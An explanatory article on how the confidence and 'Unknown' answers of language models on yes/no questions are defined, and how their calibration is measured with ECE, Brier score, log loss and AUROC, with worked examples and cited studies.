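# Calibration and abstention in large language models answering yes/no questions

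## What do confidence and "Unknown" mean for a yes/no question?

A large language model, a program trained to predict text, can answer a yes/no question and estimate the probability that its answer is correct. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?", with a Wikipedia passage stating that the ice hockey team reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost. A model might answer "no" and put the probability that "no" is correct at 0.9, which is its confidence. It could instead abstain, or decline to answer, by replying "Unknown".

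Anyone who relies on a model's answers has to decide which to accept and which to check. A confidence of 0.9 helps only if about 90% of the answers given at 0.9 are correct. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. An "Unknown" is a cruder signal that removes the question from the answered set, which changes the accuracy and calibration measured on the remaining questions. Judging whether a statement is true or false is also a yes/no question, with "true" in place of "yes".

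### P(yes) and answer confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for two quantities. P(yes) is the probability the model gives to "yes" (or "true"). Answer confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. In the Sharks example, P(yes) is 0.1 and answer confidence is 0.9. For a model that picks the more likely answer, answer confidence is the larger of P(yes) and 1 − P(yes).

The most direct way to get P(yes) is to read it off the model's internal scores, as Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, did with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by the total turns them into probabilities. At the first token of the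 reply, take the score $u_{yes}$ for "Yes" and the score $u_{no}$ for "No". If the total covers only these two tokens, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{u_{yes}}}{e^{u_{yes}} + e^{u_{no}}}$$

Confidence in "no" depends on whether it is calculated over the whole vocabulary or only over the "Yes" and "No" tokens. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.54, "Yes" has 0.06, and other openings such as "The" or "According" share the remaining 0.40. The same probabilities then give a confidence in "no" of 0.54 over the whole vocabulary and 0.54/0.60 = 0.9 over the two tokens. The choice of token also matters, because Llama 2 has one "Yes" token for the start of a word and another that can appear anywhere.

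Many studies instead ask the model to state the number, known as its stated confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) prompts the model to pick the more likely of yes and no, even when unsure, and then to give the percent probability that its answer is correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability for every option and took the most probable option as the model's answer. They divided each probability by the total when the probabilities did not sum to 1, so 0.9 for "true" and 0.6 for "false" would become 0.6 and 0.4.

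P(yes) can also be computed without asking the model anything. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability the model assigns to a claim's wording after a description of factual statements, and again after a description of non-factual ones. If true and false claims are equally common and the wording is four times as likely after the factual description, Bayes' rule gives a 0.8 probability that the claim is true. In practice, the method adjusts for the claim's length and averages over five pairs of descriptions, so the result is an approximation. The different methods of computing P(yes) may disagree on a given question, and good calibration under one doesn't establish good calibration under another.

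### What changes with only two answers

Random guessing scores about 50% on yes/no questions, compared with 25% on questions with four options. Always answering "yes" also scores 50% if the test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. But about 62% of BoolQ's training questions have the answer "yes", so a model with 65% accuracy on them does only about 3 percentage points better than always answering "yes".

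Answer confidence also has a floor. If a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" sum to 1 and it picks the larger, its answer confidence can't fall below 0.5. A confidence of 0.5 therefore means that the model has no preference, whereas on a question with four options, where the floor is 0.25, it means that the model favours one option quite strongly.

If a results file shows "yes" with a confidence of 0.3, either the model was incoherent or the number isn't answer confidence. A 0.3 chance that "yes" is correct means a 0.7 chance that "no" is, so the model should have answered "no". In a four-option question, a confidence of 0.3 in the chosen answer could be sensible, with the other options at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. An easy mistake is to store P(yes) in a column that readers take for answer confidence. An answer of "no" with P(yes) at 0.3 is coherent, and its answer confidence is 0.7.

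Real models break the coherence condition. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidences that models stated for four mutually exclusive options added up to well over 100%. I expect the same failure on yes/no questions, because a model can also state 0.8 confidence in "yes" in one reply and 0.7 confidence in "no" in another.

The floor also doesn't apply when someone else has supplied the answer. In one test, Michael and colleagues showed models an answer, deliberately false about half the time, and asked how likely it was to be correct. A confidence of 0.1 is reasonable here because it is P(yes) for the question "Is this answer correct?".

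### Where the questions come from

BoolQ holds about 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. When three of its creators rechecked 110 examples, their labels matched the originals 90% of the time, and about half of the mismatches were debatable. At that rate, a model with perfect judgement would score around 90% and would look overconfident if it gave every answer a probability of 1. Studies that report BoolQ accuracy may also have used different tasks. Michael and colleagues, for example, left out the passages and used the questions as true/false trivia, which tests memory rather than reading.

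*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of the same name with 1,430 conclusions, each with a set of premises and the label True, False or Unknown. In one example, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the five types other than Ocellated. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore True, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because the premises don't mention Joey.

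FLD (Formal Logic Deduction) has the same three-way form, but a program generates its items. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) filled logical structures with random content, such as hamburgers that run, so that world knowledge doesn't help. They made the Unknown items by deleting facts that the proof needs.

Other studies use claims that a model must judge from memory. Srey and colleagues used 48,680 true and false statements on six topics, in eight languages.

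### Three meanings of "Unknown"

A gold Unknown is a question whose correct label is "Unknown" because the given information does not settle it, as with Joey the possible turkey. A model that replies "Unknown" to such a question has solved the problem, and may be 99% confident in its answer. FOLIO and FLD contain gold Unknowns. BoolQ has none because it includes only questions that an annotator could answer with yes or no from the article. A collection of true and false claims also has none.

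A chosen Unknown is an "Unknown" answer that the model itself selects. That answer is correct for the question about Joey, but wrong for "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey", because eliminating the other five types proves the conclusion. Answering "Unknown" when the correct label is yes or no, as in Tom's case, is a false abstention.

In an assigned Unknown, a later step replaces the model's yes or no with "Unknown" because the confidence was low. Suppose a model answers "yes" to BoolQ's question "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?" with confidence 0.55, and a program then changes every answer with confidence below 0.7 to "Unknown". The final label is "Unknown", even though the model gave an answer.

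*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, gives a formal rule that separates the reasons for abstaining. A system following it abstains if the question's answerability $a(x)$ is below one threshold, or if the confidence $c(x, y)$ in the answer $y$ is below another. A further condition, on human values, has little relevance here. The answerability test is meant to identify gold Unknowns, and the confidence test produces assigned ones. Many published results combine the two in a single "Unknown" column, which can't be interpreted.

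Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, published enough detail to take such a column apart. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 204 FOLIO problems in logical notation, without letting it reason in writing first, and it answered "Unknown" on 57.4% of them. Their other percentages work out to these counts:

| Correct label | Answered "Unknown" | Correct True/False | Wrong True/False | Total |
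|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or False | 56 | 69 | 10 | 135 |
| Unknown | 61 | – | 8 | 69 |
| All | 117 | 69 | 18 | 204 |

Nearly half of the 117 "Unknown" answers were false abstentions. This can't be determined from the total alone, because only 69 questions had the gold label Unknown, so the number of false abstentions could have been anywhere from 48 to 117. If a confidence threshold had then replaced ten of the 69 correct True/False answers with "Unknown", the total would have risen to 127 and accuracy would have fallen from 130 correct labels to 120, with no change in the model.

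The 56 false abstentions may not all express doubt. Huang and colleagues call them "epistemic", meaning that they come from uncertainty, instability or caution. But the prompt told the model to use "Unknown" only when the premises leave both answers possible, not when it doubts its own reasoning. A model that followed this instruction but missed a proof would also have answered "Unknown", perhaps with high confidence.

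A model's overall "Unknown" rate also depends on the proportion of test questions whose gold label is Unknown. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, offered three models "Unknown" as an extra option on FLD and FOLIO. The models chose it on 85.1% of the questions labeled Unknown and 34.5% of those labeled True or False. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would give a rate of about 60%, roughly 25 points from the rate for either group. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring false abstention on separate sets of 250 True and 250 False items, where guessing between the two labels scores 50%.

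### From raw output to scored label

Evaluations often take several steps to turn a model's first answer into the label they score for accuracy. Any such sequence of steps is an answer-rewriting pipeline. A full pipeline includes a first answer, a revision, parsing, relabelling and scoring, but many evaluations skip the revision or the relabelling.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran BoolQ through a pipeline of this kind. The model answers, then receives the question again with its answer and an instruction to reconsider. In some versions it must reply KEEP or CHANGE, and a fixed rule decides which answer stands, so the model's new answer may not become the final one. A parser then searches the text for an explicit yes or no. If it finds neither, Zhang flags the reply as invalid and counts it as incorrect.

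Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, sort each pair of first and final answers by whether the parser could read both, only the first, only the final one, or neither. They too score unreadable answers as wrong, so a model can appear to correct itself just by writing its final answer in a form the parser can read. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model as the parser, with a separate prompt to extract the final answer and stated confidence from each reply and enter "ABSTAIN" if the model being tested declined to answer.

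Relabelling includes the confidence threshold that creates assigned Unknowns, but it can also turn an "Unknown" into a definite answer. Huang and colleagues built a procedure that asks about a statement and about its negation. If only one of the two gets a definite answer, the procedure uses that answer to replace the "Unknown" on the other.

Suppose the Sharks question goes through all of these steps. The model first answers "no" with confidence 0.9. When told to reconsider, it writes "They did reach the finals, so perhaps yes." The parser extracts "yes" and finds no new confidence. If the software keeps the old confidence, it records "yes, 0.9", although the 0.9 applied to "no". If a relabelling step treats a missing confidence as a low one, the answer is recorded as "Unknown" and the question counts as an abstention. In both cases, the results leave out the model's first answer, which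 was correct.

### The 100-question example

The following test is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model answers 100 questions, each of which has yes or no as its correct label. "Unknown" is not among the options, so every reply is a forced answer. The model uses only three levels of answer confidence:

| Answer confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
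| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| All (average 0.80) | 100 | 73 | 73% |

The model is overconfident at every confidence level, and by 7 percentage points overall. Its confidence is still informative, since accuracy rises with each level. At 0.60, its accuracy is little better than chance. Replacing the 30 answers at that level with "Unknown" would remove 14 wrong answers but also 16 correct ones.

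## How is calibration measured when there are only two answers?

The 7-point overconfidence in the 100-question example doesn't show which answers are wrong or whether checking the low-confidence ones would catch the errors. Researchers use several other measures for those purposes, and each misses something. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each question. Findings about a measure from image classifiers or multiple-choice tests therefore also apply to yes/no questions, although the scores themselves may not.

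### Reliability diagrams, overconfidence and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The three points in the example, (0.95, 0.90), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.53), all lie below the diagonal, which means overconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the method to a table from 1920 that compared forecast chances of rain with how often it rained.

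Lane (2025) warns in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that placing each point at the centre of its bin, as some diagrams do, can mislead. If the answers at 0.80 fell in a bin running from 0.7 to 0.8, their point would move to 0.75, and a gap of 10 percentage points would look like 5. The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, as Giovannotti and Gammerman did by varying the size of the circles.

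Signed overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, here 0.80 − 0.73 = 0.07. A negative value means underconfidence. Some papers subtract confidence from accuracy instead, so the sign needs checking. The measure requires no bins, but opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half of its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half scores zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents bins from cancelling each other by taking the absolute gap in each one. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, then

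$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

In the example, ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.07. This equals signed overconfidence only because all three groups are overconfident. If some were underconfident, ECE would be larger than signed overconfidence.

With two possible answers, ECE also depends on which probability it uses. Giovannotti and Gammerman used P(yes) and compared its average in each bin with the share of questions whose label was "yes". If ECE uses the model's confidence in its answer, a "yes" at 0.8 and a "no" at 0.8 fall in the same bin, which can hide a bias towards "yes".

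### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

At confidence 0.95, a correct answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The three groups in the example add 3.7, 6.6 and 7.6, so the Brier score is 17.9/100 = 0.179. P(yes) and answer confidence give the same Brier score on yes/no questions. If P(yes) is 0.1 and the label is "no", the error is 0.1 either way. The original definition of the score adds the squared errors for both answers, which would double the example's score to 0.358.

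The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't improve the expected score by reporting a probability other than the true one. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports $q$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is smallest, at zero, only when $q = p$.

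This result depends on squaring the error. With the absolute error, the expected score would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. When $p$ is above 0.5, this falls steadily as $q$ rises, so a model that is 60% sure would get the lowest expected score by reporting 100%. Confidence in a yes/no answer is never below 0.5, so the absolute error would reward overstated confidence in almost every case.

The Brier score also splits into parts that explain it. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers at confidence $c_k$, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $a$ the overall accuracy. Then

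$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

In the example, the Brier score is 0.0053 (calibration) − 0.0234 (resolution) + 0.1971 (base rate) = 0.179. The calibration term is like ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is higher when the model's confidence levels better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The base-rate term, the largest of the three, is the score of a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.73.

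Lane's description of the base-rate term as a property of the data holds for P(yes), where the base rate is the share of "yes" labels. For answer confidence, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score even if its calibration is worse. A model that answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 1 has a Brier score of 0.10, well below 0.179. Yet its ECE is 0.10, and it reports the same confidence for the ten wrong answers as for the 90 correct ones.

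The split is informative only when several answers share a confidence value. If every value is different, each group holds one answer and the calibration term equals the whole score. Lane therefore considers the split less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, who favour round numbers. But language models that state their confidence often give round numbers too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. Models probably do the same on yes/no questions, since the pattern seems to come from the numbers they tend to write.

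### Log loss

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is another proper scoring rule. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

The example scores 0.540. As with the Brier score, P(yes) and answer confidence give the same result.

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at confidence 0.95, 9.2 at 0.9999, and infinite at 1. Moving one of the example's wrong answers from 0.95 to 0.9999 would raise the log loss from 0.540 to 0.602, but the Brier score by only 0.001. Log loss therefore suits applications where a confident error is disastrous. However, one mislabelled question can dominate the result, which is a real risk with BoolQ's imperfect labels.

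Giovannotti and Gammerman preferred the Brier score because log loss gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer made with 100% confidence. This problem is common when models state their own confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and got only 79% of those right, so its log loss would be infinite. An analyst could cap confidence at 99% or 99.9%, but the penalty for a wrong answer at the cap would then be 4.6 or 6.9, depending on which cap the analyst arbitrarily chose.

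### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 73 × 27 = 1,971 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,122 of them, and 557 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (1,122 + 278.5)/1,971 = 0.71.

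Some papers, including Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's, omit the term for ties from the formula. Applied as written, their version would give 0.57 instead of 0.71 for the example. The difference is negligible for probabilities taken from a model's internal scores, which are rarely equal, but large for stated confidences that cluster on a few values.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the example's model reported 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise to 0.25.

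For yes/no questions, AUROC can also be computed on P(yes), which is easy to confuse with AUROC on answer confidence. Giovannotti and Gammerman used this version, which is the chance that a question labelled "yes" gets a higher P(yes) than one labelled "no". It measures how well the model separates the two labels, whereas AUROC on answer confidence measures how well the model separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives P(yes) as either 0.9 or 0.1 and is right 90% of the time for both labels. Its AUROC is 0.9 on P(yes) but 0.5 on answer confidence, because all its answers have the same confidence.

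### Why no single number is enough

A model that always reports 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are correct, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose which answers to trust. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats.

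The table compares this model with the 100-question example and three variants of that example. The variants keep all 100 answers and change only the reported confidence at the three levels.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.179 | 0.540 | 0.71 |
| Matched to accuracy: 0.90, 0.70, 0.53 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.521 | 0.71 |
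| Always 0.73 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 | 0.50 |
| Inflated: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.258 | 1.040 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.5, on a balanced test | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

ECE can't distinguish the useful second row from the useless third, and AUROC can't distinguish the second from the fourth. The Brier score and log loss order the four versions of the example sensibly, but a poor score on either isn't enough to tell whether the cause is bad calibration, weak ranking or low accuracy.

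Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied the third row's method to an image classifier with 85% accuracy, replacing each confidence with the average accuracy on a separate set of images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the three standard recalibration methods they tested. Accuracy didn't change, because the classifier's answers stayed the same, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 and log loss more than doubled. Reporting only accuracy and ECE, as several influential papers have done, would have made this look like a success. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error.

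Real methods can show the same conflict without anyone gaming the measure. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) tested a method that splits a reply into claims and gives each a confidence. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on short-answer trivia, the method's ECE was 0.006, against 0.090 for a simple baseline. But its Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.163), and so was its AUROC (0.623 against 0.765). Part of the difference may come from scoring claims instead of whole replies. Even so, someone choosing by ECE would pick the method that is worse at flagging errors.

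*JUCAL* (2026) reasonably treats a very high ECE on its own as a sign of inaccurate confidence, but warns that uninformative models can get a low one.

*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing ECE with MacroCE, which averages the absolute error on correct answers and on wrong answers separately, then averages the two results, so that a few wrong answers count as much as many correct ones. On short-answer questions, a standard recalibration cut one system's ECE from 0.482 to 0.027 but left its MacroCE almost unchanged, at 0.442 before and 0.444 after. MacroCE does detect confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. But like absolute error, it isn't proper, so it is a poor guide to whether a reported 0.8 means 80%. The 100-question example scores 0.44, and would improve to 0.33 if the model reported 1 for its top group and 0 for everything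 else, including the group with 70% accuracy.

### How bins change ECE

A language model's answers are rarely spread evenly over the confidence scale. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but about half of them stay empty because confidence in the chosen answer cannot be below 0.5. If most answers have confidence above 0.9, a single bin may hold nearly all of them.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Suppose 26 of the example's 30 answers at 0.80 had been correct, instead of 21. That group would be underconfident by 2 answers, and the group at 0.95 overconfident by 2. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.06. With four bins, both fall in the one from 0.75 to 1, their errors cancel, and ECE drops to 0.02. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates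 the true calibration error. Using a root-mean-square version of ECE, they measured an error of about 0.02 for one recalibrated image classifier with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice as large.

The position of the bin edges can matter even more. Suppose that, on a balanced test, a model gives P(yes) = 0.501 for every "yes" question and 0.499 for every "no" question. With ten equal bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.499. With 15 equal bins, both groups fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. Adding more bins doesn't fix this, because ECE is discontinuous even when it is computed without bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses how an arbitrarily small change in a model's probabilities can cause a jump in its ECE.

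Such extreme cases are rare in practice. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) scored the same confidences under five binning rules and got ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156. After the best recalibration, the ECEs ran from 0.065 to 0.091, a proportionally wider range. The recalibration methods ranked in the same order under all five rules. The choice of binning rule therefore matters most when models are well calibrated or have similar ECEs.

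### Small samples and alternatives to fixed bins

Small samples usually push ECE upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model will, by chance, get slightly too many or too few answers right in each bin, and ECE counts both as error because it takes absolute values. Suppose a model's true accuracies exactly matched the example's three confidence levels of 95%, 80% and 60%. On 100 questions, its ECE would still average about 0.05, so the example's 0.07 is only weak evidence of miscalibration. Adding bins increases this bias, since each bin then holds fewer answers.

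Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in these estimates by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect miscalibration only when it was above 10%. Detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. These figures would differ for a different spread of confidences from the one they simulated, but they suggest caution about small differences in ECE on a test of a few hundred questions.

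Their results favour equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, so none is nearly empty. They also proposed ECE-sweep, which adds equal-mass bins until accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. A fall would probably be noise, because a sensible model shouldn't be less accurate when it is more confident. ECE-sweep had the least bias on realistic simulated models. On perfectly calibrated ones, it did worse than a debiased version of ECE that estimates the error due to chance in each bin and subtracts it. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep throughout. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins and sets their number from the sample size, with 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

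Equal-mass bins work less well for stated confidence. If a model reports 100 on 68% of the questions, those identical values must be split among six or seven of the ten bins, perhaps by their order in the file. Chance differences between these bins then add to ECE. Grouping answers by exact value, as in the 100-question example, avoids this when a model uses only a few values, though rare values may need merging.

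Smooth ECE uses no bins. To estimate accuracy near a confidence of 0.8, Błasiok and Nakkiran average over all the answers, weighting them by a bell curve centered at 0.8. The method sets the curve's width in proportion to the calibration error it finds, so the analyst has nothing to tune. Small changes in confidence no longer cause large jumps in the score. The model with P(yes) at 0.499 and 0.501 would score about 0.02, close to the 0 it would get by reporting 0.5 every time. Like binned ECE, smooth ECE measures only calibration, so it needs to be reported with a proper score and AUROC. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, replacing every confidence with the average accuracy also reduced smooth ECE to 0.002.

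## How well does models' confidence match their accuracy?

Most language models are overconfident on yes/no questions. When Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on BoolQ, the stated confidence of ten exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the model's training, how researchers obtain its confidence scores, and whether anyone corrects those scores afterwards.

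### Reading the "yes" and "no" tokens

A model can open its reply with "No", "no" or "NO", with or without a space in front, and each version is a separate token. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True" and of "False" before comparing the two. The same can be done for "yes" and "no". If $V_{yes}$ and $V_{no}$ are the sets of spellings and $u_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

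$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{yes}} e^{u_v}}{\sum_{v \in V_{yes}} e^{u_v} + \sum_{v \in V_{no}} e^{u_v}}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "No", 0.14 to "no", 0.02 to "Yes" and 0.04 to "yes". Its confidence in a negative answer is 0.40/0.42 = 0.95 if only the capitalised tokens are counted, and 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 if all four are.

Dividing by the total, or renormalising, can matter even more. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared raw and renormalised probabilities on BoolQ for five open models in *Know When You're Wrong*. Renormalising raised the AUROC of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.788. The raw probability is low when the model is uncertain about its answer, but also when it was likely to start with some other word, which has little to do with being wrong. However, AUROC fell slightly for two of the five models, Qwen3 30B and GLM-4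 9B.

Leaving out some spellings of an answer can change which option is counted as the model's choice. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Jais, an Arabic-centred model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Jais often replied with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one. On the Arabic questions, Latin letters received 48% of the probability, and the two alphabets together received 93%. Counting both changed the chosen option on 35% of the questions, although accuracy and AUROC barely changed. The same problem could arise with yes/no questions in a language that has several common words for "yes".

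Limited access to token probabilities also makes confidence harder to measure. OpenAI's interface gave Michael and colleagues only GPT-4o's five most likely tokens, and they assigned a probability of zero to any answer option not among them. On a yes/no question, a missing "yes" would make the calculated confidence in "no" exactly 1.

Token probabilities are also a much weaker measure of confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is no", the next token will almost certainly be "no", however doubtful the earlier steps were. The probability then mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat what it has just written.

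### Asking the model, once or many times

To obtain P(True), the researcher shows the model the question and its earlier answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability the model assigns to "True" relative to "False". On a yes/no question, this gives a second estimate of the model's confidence in its answer, and a value below 0.5 means that the model now rates the other answer as more likely.

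Phalod tested whether the extra query is worth making, using two multiple-choice tests. On hard reasoning questions, it raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC of the small model TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones. The gains would probably be smaller on yes/no questions, because Phalod's main baseline averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option, which is a poor measure when options differ in length. "Yes" and "no" are usually one token each, so the baseline would be stronger.

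Stated confidence needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any model. Michael and colleagues asked models for brief reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, between 46% and nearly 100% of the confidences stated on BoolQ were multiples of 5%. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they also recorded token probabilities, which were higher than the stated confidences and usually had a slightly worse expected calibration error (ECE). But they read those probabilities after the model had written its reasoning, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison.

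A third approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of replies that agree as the confidence. If eight of ten replies are "no", the confidence in "no" is 0.8. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with stated confidence, P(True) and a method that combines token probabilities, on science and mathematics questions that required long answers. Only agreement was well calibrated. The result should carry over to yes/no questions fairly well, because in the multiple-choice tests the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. One difference is that "incorrect" was the right judgement for three options out of four.

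Measuring confidence by agreement requires ten replies per question, and the estimate is still coarse. A model that says "no" 90% of the time will give ten identical replies in about 35% of cases, so its measured confidence will be 1 rather than 0.9. Agreement also doesn't reveal a misconception that the model repeats every time.

### Comparing a claim's likelihood under two descriptions

Srey and colleagues compare the probability of a claim's wording after a factual description, $q_1$, with its probability after a non-factual one, $q_0$. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, Bayes' rule gives

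$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the wording was four times as likely after the factual description, which gave a probability of 0.8 because half of all claims were true. If only a quarter are true, the same evidence gives 0.57.

The case for this method is that errors cancel. A rare name or a clumsy phrase makes the wording less likely under both descriptions, so it drops out of the ratio. Srey and colleagues put a bound on the benefit. Suppose the errors in $\ln q_1$ and $\ln q_0$ have the same mean, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and that $\pi$ is right. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds 1/4, so the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

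$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $s = 1$, the limit is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for errors with a correlation of 0.9. Only measurement can show whether the errors are that strongly correlated. The comparison does have a higher AUROC (0.69) than either likelihood alone (0.63 and 0.60).

These are averages over small open models and eight languages, on true and false statements. All three measures use P(true) and the statement's label.

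| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), raw probability of "True" | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| P(True), "True" against "False" | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Likelihood under two descriptions | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

Both versions of P(True) had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 from always giving a probability of 0.5, and the likelihood method scored only slightly better than 0.25. The likelihood method's low average ECE comes largely from Hindi and Thai, where ECE was about 0.06 but AUROC only about 0.6, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 0.5. In English, ECE was much higher, at 0.158, but the probabilities were far more useful, with an AUROC of 0.778.

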